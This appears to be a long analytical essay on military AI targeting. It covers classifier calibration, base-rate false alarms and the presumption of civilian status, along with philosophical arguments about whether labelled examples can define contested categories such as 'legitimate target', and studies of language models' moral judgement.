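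The counts also have problems. Much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and Airwars says in *US Forces in Somalia* that establishing who carried out a strike is increasingly hard. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, calls the data an important source but warns that its broad criteria risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. Comparisons with later years will be even harder because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

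Even a clear rise in deaths per strike would not show that proxies caused it, because a strike on a correctly identified fighter can also kill a bystander. The same doubt applies to a case in Iraq, where Central Command said Maven had helped identify the targets. The United States later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish whether anyone mistook him for a fighter or he was just nearby.

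### Would a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

People relied on bad proxies long before they had software. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told NPR that over the past 20 years many civilians had died because US troops mistook them for threats. A soldier who thinks a van may be carrying a bomb has seconds to decide and a strong reason to assume it is. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers could set it to wait for better evidence.

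A machine might also combine the evidence better. With enough correctly labelled journeys, a network could learn that driving at night and driving towards the compound often go together among people who live there, and so not count them as separate grounds for suspicion. Engineers could test the network in a way that nobody can test a soldier, by changing the man in a video to a woman, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the answer changes. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

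Wu and Zhang made much the same argument for their face classifier, which they said had no emotions, no biases and no fatigue. But it had learned from convictions, and they later admitted that treating those as the truth was "a serious oversight". A network that learns from the decisions of frightened soldiers can reproduce the results of their fear even though it has no emotions. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. Amplification is not inevitable, but it is a serious danger because software can apply a soldier's bad rule of thumb to everyone it is used on, not just the people at one checkpoint.

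Fear also explains only some of the human errors. Drone crews are in no personal danger, yet a drone strike killed Ahmadi's family in Kabul, and another killed a woman and a child in Somalia in 2018. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) found that the Somalia strike had followed standard procedures. If the procedures allow weak proxies, a calmer operator will apply those proxies more consistently.

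Shabibi writes that there is no evidence Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon is secretive about which strikes used it, so there would be little public evidence either way. A fair test would give soldiers and software the same footage of people whose status investigators later established, and count the civilians each wrongly marked as targets.

With such a test, somebody would still have to decide how long to wait. When the aircraft fired its warning shots at Barisha, the van was about 180 metres from the American troops. At 24 kilometres an hour, it would have reached them in 27 seconds. A machine could have watched it for most of that time, but if the van had been carrying a bomb, the delay would have endangered the soldiers. Whoever sets the machine's threshold decides how much of that risk the soldiers should bear to spare a van full of farm workers.

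## Confidence, doubt and rare targets

Whoever sets such a threshold assumes that the classifier's scores match how often it is right. A rule to report only vehicles that score at least 0.9 for "hostile" is careful only if about nine in ten of those vehicles really are hostile.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A network first gives each class on its list a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

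pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k. Raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus give "tank" a final score of 0.94. Engineers call the highest final score the network's confidence, but the formula does not ensure that 94 per cent of such answers are right. Training also tends to push confidence too high. The loss, −log p, keeps falling as p approaches one, so a network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its loss further by raising its confidence.

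Calibration is agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.95 on 600 images and is right on 90 per cent of them. On another 400 its average confidence is 0.70 and it is right on 75 per cent. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05, or five percentage points. The network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other.

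A network can have a low calibration error even when its confidence is wrong for every type of vehicle. Suppose it always reports 0.9, and is right on 99 per cent of tanks and 81 per cent of lorries. If tanks and lorries are equally common, its calibration error is zero, but its score is too low for tanks and too high for lorries. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a classifier can even be perfectly calibrated and useless, if it gives every image the same score and that score matches the overall average.

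The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, T. With T = 2, the tank's score falls from 0.94 to 0.74, and "tank" is still the answer. Engineers choose T using held-out images with known labels. Those images normally come from the original collection, so T corrects the network's overconfidence only for images like those.

### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

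In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the best-known military example, a test of an experimental target recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 per cent.

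The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change made the program fail. Simpson did not say how many images there were or how the program arrived at its figure of 90 per cent. He blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data". The wrong training data explains the wrong answers, but not the lack of any warning. An officer who saw only the 90 per cent figure would have had no reason to stop using the program, even though it was right only a quarter of the time.

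### Calibration since then

Lehmann and colleagues show that the problem persists. They tested 16 networks, half of them first trained on satellite or aerial images, on four collections of overhead pictures. On clear pictures the networks averaged 84 per cent accuracy, with a calibration error of about four points. When the researchers added simulated cloud at the middle of five levels, accuracy fell to 34 per cent. Calibration error rose to 40 points for the networks first trained on overhead images and to 24 for those first trained on everyday photographs. Nearly all the calibration errors were towards overconfidence.

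Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear pictures, increased these errors slightly, to 40.3 and 25.1 points. Testing on clear pictures also did not help to choose between networks. The networks' calibration rankings on clear and cloudy pictures agreed at 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on overhead imagery have learned to ignore disturbances in a picture. Their internal description of a scene changes little when cloud covers it, so there is little to lower their confidence. The measurements fit that explanation but do not prove it, and one of the networks, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its internal description also changed little.

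These networks sorted scenes by land use, not vehicles by type, and the cloud was artificial. Radar passes through cloud, but adding it does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of land mapping from combined optical and radar images, found that several of the strongest models were still overconfident in cloudy areas, although its own model was not.

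Other recent work is more encouraging. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and that their calibration mostly improved on corrupted versions. But this was because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which cancelled some of the original underconfidence. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of corruption. It cut the calibration error of one network, ConvNeXt, from 9.4 points to 1.6 on ordinary photographs, but left another, EVA, worse calibrated under the two most severe grades of corruption than it was without scaling.

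For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, including medical scans and wildlife photographs, and tested them on images that reflected real changes of place or equipment. Models adapted from large general-purpose networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. However, methods that improved calibration under new conditions often worsened it under the original conditions. A buyer who measures calibration only on the original collection may therefore reject the safer system.

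Overconfidence in new conditions is common but not universal, and its size depends on the network, the task and the change in conditions. No figure from photographs or land mapping shows how far to trust a confidence score on a particular army's radar images. Zhou and colleagues still list reliable measures of uncertainty among the things radar recognition needs.

### A vehicle the network has no name for

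All these tests used classes that the network had been trained on. Given a vehicle of any other class, the network still has to choose one from its list, because the softmax scores for the listed classes must add up to one and the highest score decides the label. A network trained only on MSTAR, for example, has to label a school bus as one of nine military vehicles or a bulldozer.

Its confidence may not reveal the problem. The softmax function uses only the differences between raw scores, so scores of −6 for tank, −9 for lorry and −10 for bus give "tank" the same confidence, 0.94, as scores of 4, 1 and 0. A vehicle that matches every class badly can therefore get as high a confidence as one that matches a tank well. Partly for this reason, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, reject unknown vehicles by measuring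 how strongly the network's last internal layer responds, rather than by relying on softmax confidence. They train that layer to respond weakly to vehicles the network should not name.

Missing data can have a similar effect even when the class is on the list. Shaya simulated an army whose reference library has images of most vehicles at most angles, with a few gaps. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten had them only at 15. Shaya repeated the experiment with a different ten each time until every type had gone without its 60-degree images once.

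When no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees, the network named 22.4 per cent of the 60-degree test images correctly. When 30 of the 40 types had such images, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 per cent, and to 2.7 per cent in one run. The network mislabelled 89.5 per cent of the ten types' images as one of the 30, compared with 75 per cent expected from guessing. It mislabelled only 1.5 per cent as another of the ten, compared with 22.5 per cent expected from guessing. The cause is probably the same as in Shaya's test at 45 degrees, where the angle itself served as a clue to the vehicle type.

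The network identified those 30 types correctly 68.6 per cent of the time, so someone who tested it only on them would think it worked tolerably well at 60 degrees. It had no "unknown" output, so a gap in its training data led it to label a vehicle as a different one.

Shaya calls these answers "confident" but reports only the names the network gave, not its confidence scores. The network was a ConvNeXt, and Hekler and colleagues found that their ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on badly corrupted photographs. Some of Shaya's wrong names may therefore have had low scores, and a threshold would have rejected those.

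### Fifty targets among 10,000 vehicles

Even a classifier that performs exactly as well in use as it did in testing can produce mostly false alarms if targets are rare. Suppose a district holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are lawful targets. The classifier flags 95 per cent of the targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98 per cent of everything else (its specificity). It then finds about 47 targets, but it also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,950 vehicles, which is 199. If π is the share of vehicles that are targets, the share of alarms that are right is

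(sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

or about 19 per cent. If new conditions lower the sensitivity to 80 per cent and the specificity to 90, it falls to about 4:

| | As tested | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged, out of 50 | About 47 | 40 |
| Other vehicles flagged, out of 9,950 | 199 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 4% |
| Accuracy over all 10,000 vehicles | 98% | 90% |

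The accuracy figures hide almost all of this. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.5 per cent accurate and find nothing.

Confidence scores that are well calibrated on a test collection will also be too high where targets are rarer. If half the vehicles in the test collection were targets, about 98 per cent of the alarms there would be right, so a score of 0.98 for each alarm would be well calibrated. In the district, the same alarms should score 0.19. Correcting the scores takes only the formula and the number of targets, but an army would need good intelligence about its enemy to know that number. The correct score depends heavily on it, since about 9 per cent of the alarms would be right with 20 targets and about 32 per cent with 100.

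If the classifier kept its original sensitivity, it could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 1,900 for nine in ten of its alarms to be right. To be 95 per cent sure that it met that standard, engineers would have to test it on about 5,600 civilian vehicles, in the conditions where the army meant to use it, without a false alarm.

### The presumption of civilian status

An alarm that is right 19 per cent of the time leaves much doubt, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets rules for such cases. Under article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must presume that objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not contributing to military action.

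Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the threshold can't be any doubt at all, because states have always attacked targets about which some doubt remained. Defenders of the presumption accept this, but they disagree with its critics about what a commander should initially assume and what it takes to change that assumption.

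Until 2023 the US military's law of war manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than is possible in war, and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Several legal scholars called this a plain error. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and the revised manual says that commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information, assessed in good faith, indicates otherwise. It adds that being a male of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target.

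In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), on Articles of War, a blog published at West Point, the Army legal adviser Michael Meier welcomed the change and maintained that it described what US forces already did. Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, objected on the same blog that the manual does not say how much information overcomes the presumption that a person is a civilian. A military lawyer would have to tell a commander to apply the presumption without being able to say when to stop. Cox also notes that the treaty's drafters deliberately wrote "considered" instead of "presumed" for people, and that under the statute of the International Criminal Court an attacker commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if aware that they are civilians. That last point concerns when a court may convict someone, not what a careful commander should do beforehand, and Cox accepts that ignoring the presumption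 could still be a lesser violation.

### Whether doubt can be a number

Cox's complaint suggests an obvious remedy, which is to name a probability. Let C be the harm of attacking a civilian, M the harm of sparing a real target, and p the probability that the person is a target. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire if (1 − p)C is smaller than pM, which means

p > C / (C + M)

If wrongly killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold is 0.9. Anyone who programs a weapon to fire has to set some threshold, so it may be better to publish it and argue about it than to leave it to an engineer. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to push the law towards precise limits, because software needs them and the law now relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander.

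Schmitt and Schauss think the certainty required depends on the whole situation, and they reject a single threshold. They express their approach in formulae but warn against using them to make decisions mechanically. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* likewise says that the legal minimum varies with conditions on the ground and may be stricter away from active fighting.

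The required certainty can vary and still be expressed as a number, since the formula gives a different threshold whenever C or M changes. But if a commander thinks that sparing the target would do four times as much harm as killing a civilian, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the formula can approve an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. That would seem to leave little of the presumption of civilian status. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) challenges the approach, common among states and scholars, of letting the required certainty rise and fall with military and humanitarian considerations.

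A more basic objection is that two cases with the same probability can differ in law. A commander who is 90 per cent sure about a lorry, and could be 99 per cent sure after keeping a drone above it for ten minutes, must wait if that is feasible. Another commander who is 90 per cent sure but has no drone may have done everything the law requires. The source of the probability may also matter. In a village where 95 per cent of the young men are fighters, a program could give every young man a score of 0.95 without any other information about him. Under the American manual, that would be speculation. A supporter of thresholds can reply that all evidence is statistical, since carrying a mortar tube counts against a man only because most people who carry one are fighters. Still, carrying the tube is something this man is doing and could stop doing.

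Nor can a probability about the facts settle a legal dispute such as the one over tanker lorries.

A probability threshold is therefore easier to defend as a minimum requirement for an attack than as sufficient grounds for one. An army could forbid any attack below 0.9 and still require its officers, above that level, to verify the target, weigh the harm to bystanders and apply the law. Even a standard of "more likely than not" would rule out an attack based only on an alarm that is right 19 per cent of the time. On its own, though, that standard would allow attacks on all 100 covered lorries, of which 70 were in military use and 30 were carrying aid. The minimum also has to apply to the real probability rather than the system's score. In the Air Force test, a score of 90 per cent corresponded to a real probability of 25 per cent.

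### Whether people catch the errors

An alarm need not lead to an attack if somebody checks it properly. Suppose reviewers in the district keep every real target and reject nine in ten of the false alarms. About 70 per cent of the vehicles they pass on will be targets. If they are rushed and reject only half of the false alarms, the share falls to about 32 per cent. After the shift, the share would be 29 per cent for the careful reviewers and 7 per cent for the rushed ones. At 72 seconds per alarm, the pace implied by the US Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour, one person would need about five hours to check the original alarms and almost 21 hours to check those after the shift.

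Nobody has published a measurement of how many wrong alerts military reviewers catch at that pace. Vestner lists automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, among the major problems of military AI. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war on Iran, and that the system for human review was underfunded. The officers who described Lavender said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name. This testimony and reporting makes missed errors likely but doesn't give a rate.

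Some officials are more confident in human checks. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if the military restricts AI to narrow uses, operators will have a good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess them. That is plausible when a program reports a tank in the middle of a lake, but less so when it assesses a covered lorry, because a reviewer who sees only the same picture is no better able to tell what is inside. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said it left the final decision to a human operator, but the protection this gives depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to decide.

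Armies can save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases in which the classifier has low confidence. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers. On clear pictures, this raised the accuracy of the rest. As simulated cloud thickened, the gain shrank to almost nothing, because many wrong answers had confidence scores as high as the right ones and would never have reached a reviewer.

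## Whether examples can define a contested moral category

A reviewer can catch a classifier's mistakes only if there is a right answer to check its output against. Whether an image shows a T-72 has a right answer, and networks still got it wrong because they relied on the grass in the image. A machine that fails on "tank", whose meaning is clear, may do even worse on "legitimate target", whose meaning is not. But the first failure doesn't imply the second, because the two tasks can go wrong for different reasons.

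A network that recognises a BTR70 by the ground around it is using the wrong feature, since the vehicle itself is in plain view. A picture of a covered lorry doesn't show whether it holds shells or aid, so neither a network nor a person can tell from the picture alone. Lawyers still disagree about whether a tanker lorry is a legitimate target when its oil funds an armed group, even if they know the cargo, the buyer and the destination.

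The radar experiments are direct evidence only that networks use the wrong features. Everyone agreed on what the MSTAR vehicles were, and a network given only the vehicles could tell them apart, so neither disputed labels nor missing information can explain why other networks relied on the grass. The experiments are a good reason to expect a network trained to recognise legitimate targets to use shortcuts too. The evidence that pictures often omit the deciding fact, and that competent people dispute the label, comes from the law.

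A network can score well on a disputed category by learning to reproduce one side's answers almost perfectly, so a good score doesn't settle whether examples can teach the category. Philosophers and lawyers were working on versions of that question long before anyone trained a network on images of tanks.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a program records three yes-or-no facts about a lorry: whether it is covered, whether it tows a gun and whether it is in a convoy. That makes eight kinds of lorry. A rule has to classify each kind as military or civilian, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Labels for five kinds eliminate all but eight rules. For each of the three unlabelled kinds, four of the remaining rules classify it as military and four as civilian, so the labels alone give no guidance on how to classify those kinds.

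In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did the same calculation for pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and the number of ways to sort those forms into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A network can classify a new picture only because its design and training method favour some rules over others. This tendency, called inductive bias, does not come from the labels.

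The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the emeralds still in the ground. Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* describes one popular answer, which is that an examined emerald would have been green even if nobody had examined it, but would not have been grue. The worry is that somebody who thinks in terms of "grue" can insist instead that the emerald would have stayed grue, and so would have been blue. Similarly, a network can learn to apply the label "tank" to vehicles on gravel if that rule fits the images it was trained on.

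In 1982 Saul Kripke drew a harder puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. His example is a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Goodman had asked which rule the evidence supports, while Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant addition all along. The person is disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, but that doesn't settle the question. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit, 2023) explains that a disposition determines what people will say, not what they ought to say. A trained network is such a disposition. It has an output for every possible image, but whether that output is a mistake depends on what people meant by the label.

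These arguments show that learning from examples works only when the learner's bias suits the category its teachers had in mind. They apply to "green", "plus" and "tank" as much as to any moral word, yet people learn all three. Networks can learn at least "tank", since they can tell the MSTAR vehicles apart without the background. So the arguments can't show that "legitimate target" in particular is a category a machine can't learn.

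Yudkowsky also claims that a general-purpose bias will not be enough for some categories, because their boundaries depend on what people value. He was criticising a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky imagined such a machine, trained on labelled smiles, frowns, cats and boats, later encountering microscopic smiley faces. The training labels are consistent with either counting these as smiles or excluding them. People exclude them at once, but only because they know what the machine is for. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is a painting.

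Hibbard replied that a machine so advanced would be unlikely to miss distinctions that are trivial for people. He was probably right about its ability, but telling two things apart doesn't settle whether they belong in the same category. A classifier may distinguish a tanker carrying fuel to the front from one carrying oil for sale, but someone still has to decide whether both are legitimate targets.

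### New cases and the purpose of a rule

Writing the rule down helps but doesn't remove the problem. In a 1957 lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". He later used the term "open texture" for the way rules written in general words leave some cases undecided.

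Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that even the core depends on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Opponents who think it an eyesore appeal to the ban on vehicles. In ordinary speech a truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet the ban hardly seems to be about memorials. Fuller thought people apply the ban to cars without hesitation because a noisy car has to stay out whether the aim is quiet or safety.

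Schauer (2008) writes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used the truck to argue that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. But a single example shows only that ordinary meaning sometimes gives a strange result. A defender of Hart could accept that result and tell the council to amend the rule, because people need to know in advance what a rule forbids.

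Even Fuller's milder point is a serious problem for a classifier. Suppose engineers train one on a thousand pictures of cars, which the rule bans, and pushchairs, which it allows. "Keep out motor vehicles" and "keep out anything noisy or dangerous" both fit every label, but the first would exclude the truck memorial and the second would allow it. A picture of the memorial would show the truck and the pedestal clearly, but the classifier would still lack the purpose of the rule.

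Fuller also imagined a law that fines people for sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train has fallen asleep sitting upright on a bench. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. A judge who relied on a perfect sleep detector would convict the passenger and acquit the man with the pillow. Fuller asked whether a judge who did the opposite would be unfaithful to the law, and plainly thought not.

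A recogniser that labels a memorial tank in a town square as a tank is right about the object class. But unless someone plans to drive it away and use it in the fighting, the tank fails both of the treaty's tests, because it contributes nothing to the fighting and destroying it would bring no military advantage. A lawyer can work this out from the two tests without having seen a labelled picture of a memorial.

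Some new cases raise considerations that nobody had to weigh before. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. He is right that labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle whether switching off her life support would be murder, because no ancient Greek was ever in that condition. The people who argued about Schiavo had no earlier case that settled the question either, and they didn't agree, but they could give reasons and respond to one another's.

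Labelled photographs from 1944 would not include a civilian who uses a phone app to report a tank's position to gunners. Melzer's criteria for direct participation in hostilities at least let lawyers start by asking whether the report is an integral part of a specific attack, even if they end up disagreeing about the answer.

### Disputes that no test can end

A test of the paint can settle a disagreement about whether a picture is in oils or tempera. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted this with a disagreement about whether the picture is a work of art, in which both sides may know everything about the picture and still differ over how to use the term. He called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested" because using them properly involves endless disputes about their proper use, even though each side has respectable arguments and evidence.

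He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points, judges or final match, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed, while others care more about direction, height or spin. Each team has supporters who think its style is how the game ought to be played and try to win others over. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Everyone may admit that this team is the "effective champion" without agreeing that it plays best.

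Gallie set several conditions for a concept of this kind. It must credit a valued achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently, and that can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept. Gallie argued that the teams are in the same contest, rather than playing different games under one name, if they all developed their styles from an exemplar whose authority they all accept. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) treats this exemplar condition, which other interpreters play down, as the key to the whole theory.

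"Legitimate target" meets most of these conditions. Lawyers weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently, and new weapons keep producing new cases. The ICRC and the United States know each other's arguments about war-sustaining objects, and both work from the definition in the 1977 treaty. But Gallie requires the term to credit an achievement, and this one grants a permission. States can also amend a treaty, and a court can decide a point for those who accept its authority, whereas Gallie's game has no such way to settle disputes. The legal category is therefore contested, but perhaps not essentially contested. The moral question of whom it is right to kill in war fits Gallie's description better, because no court ruling could end that dispute.

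Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, points out that Gallie challenged the tendency to look for sharper definitions or better data in cases of this kind. A training set can't be neutral in the dispute. If one side writes the labels, the network learns that side's use of the term. If 20 labellers vote on each picture, it learns which side had more supporters among them, which in Gallie's game would identify only the effective champion.

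### Whether moral categories have a pattern to find

Even if everybody applied a moral category in the same way, it might have no pattern that a camera could pick up. Most philosophers accept that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that this doesn't mean all cruel actions share a feature that a person could describe without the idea of cruelty. A slap, a joke and a silence can each be cruel, and a surgeon's cut usually isn't. If no such feature exists, someone who knew only the non-moral descriptions could memorise any number of cruel acts and still not know how to classify the next one. Philosophers call this "shapelessness".

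Frank Jackson, Michael Smith and Philip Pettit, who also wrote on rule-following, replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out their main argument from learning. People have finite minds and meet a finite number of examples, yet they can apply moral words to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that people have recognised something the examples share. It need not be a single feature. Some games involve a ball, others a board and others a score, and "has a ball, a board or a score" could still be a pattern of sorts.

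Tsu sides with critics of this reply. One of them, Jay Garfield, argued that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case it is odd that nobody has stated it. Neural networks have weakened that objection, because a network that recognises a ZSU from every side has learned a complicated pattern that none of its engineers could write down.

McDowell's own case is also weaker than it may look. Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell gave no direct argument that moral categories are shapeless. McDowell argued only that shapelessness is compatible with his starting point, that actions can't differ morally without differing in some other way. Väyrynen adds that there may be no physical feature that all pains share, or that all beliefs share, so shapelessness, if it exists, may not be specific to morality.

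An image classifier would have trouble even if Jackson and his colleagues were right, because the pattern they describe depends on all the facts that bear on a judgement, including those that aren't visible. In their example, somebody learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, so the action seems right, and later that many more people died as a result, so it seems wrong again. A photograph of the action would have been the same throughout. If McDowell is right, the learner needs to understand the moral outlook that groups the cases together, which labelled pictures don't supply.

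### What people have besides examples

Examples clearly matter a lot in learning the word "unfair", since children hear it applied to a limited number of cases and then use it for new ones. But nobody teaches the word by examples alone. A girl who complains that it is unfair for her brother to stay up later hears that he is older and needs less sleep, a reason she can try out on other cases, such as who gets more pocket money. She also knows that people call something unfair to get somebody to change it. She may answer that nobody has to get up on Saturdays, and sometimes her parents give way.

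Pettit's solution to Kripke's puzzle relies on practices like these. Training makes people sensitive to a class of things, much as it does with animals. Acting together makes them aware of the class as something they share. Teaching and learning from one another leads them to treat a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake, and to look for the cause. This works well for "red" or "tomato", but less well for Gallie's contested concepts, where both sides of a disagreement may be thinking clearly.

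In supervised learning, when the network's answer differs from the label, training changes the network, not the label. An image classifier therefore learns only one side's answers in a dispute over what counts as a legitimate target, and it can't ask for the reason behind a label or persuade the labeller to change it. An officer can take part in that dispute. After calling a lorry a legitimate target, the officer may have to justify the decision to a commander, a court or the driver's family, and a good argument from any of them may change how other officers use the term.

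These are limits of a program that turns pictures into labels. Much of what the girl learned from her parents also exists in writing.

### Machines trained on moral language

Large language models have trained on enormous amounts of text in which people make moral judgements, give reasons for them and argue about them. If McDowell is right that a learner has to pick up the moral outlook itself, this text is a much better source for it than a collection of images. The models perform well enough to show that machines can learn moral words from examples, at least to some extent.

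In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. On examples left out of training, it matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. It disapproved of killing a bear, accepted killing one to save a child, and disapproved again if the aim was to please the child. The researchers also wrote 259 situations that added details to simple actions, and Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's. When trained on only a thousandth of the examples, it still matched 86.9 per cent of the labels, so most of its ability probably came from text it had trained on earlier. These results support Jackson and his colleagues, at least where somebody has already described the situation in words.

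Delphi outscored GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent, but this comparison is less informative because only Delphi had trained on this crowd's answers. Part of the gap may reflect that training.

That crowd consisted mainly of educated white Americans, and Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. In a test of about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent, most often those about poor or homeless people and others of low social standing. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Its answers evidently reflected both how Americans describe the world and how they would like it to be. An early public version also gave wrong answers to questions about genocide for a greater good, which hardly anyone finds difficult.

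Such tests usually present situations with the morally important facts already picked out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes models look better than they are. Six language models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any of five skills, such as noticing what matters and weighing it. The researchers then used 12 new scenarios that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details, and added answers by professional philosophers.

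| Who noticed what matters? | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better than lay people | No clear difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better | Worse |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | Worse |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference |

The reversal is modest. Under the study's statistical model, judges would prefer Claude's answer to the lay person's about 54 per cent of the time on the published scenarios and 41 per cent on the new ones. The comparison also favoured the lay people, because the researchers used only the best of several human answers to each scenario. All the models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The scenarios were about personal dilemmas, and Kilov and colleagues deliberately left out legal and political questions, so the study does not test how well any model judges targets.

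A drone image of a road has no labels showing which details matter. Before any moral reasoning can start, a person or program has to notice that the sacks on a lorry matter and its colour doesn't. If a recogniser outputs only "lorry, 0.90", a language model won't have the facts it needs to apply the law, even if its legal reasoning is perfect.

### What accuracy means when the labels are in dispute

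Delphi's 92.8 per cent measures agreement with a particular group of people, and Jiang and colleagues say they do not necessarily endorse that group's judgements. Kilov and colleagues compare such systems to a program that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematics questions. It would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A proof can show that such a belief is wrong, but the two sides in a moral dispute may not even agree on what would show that a common judgement is wrong.

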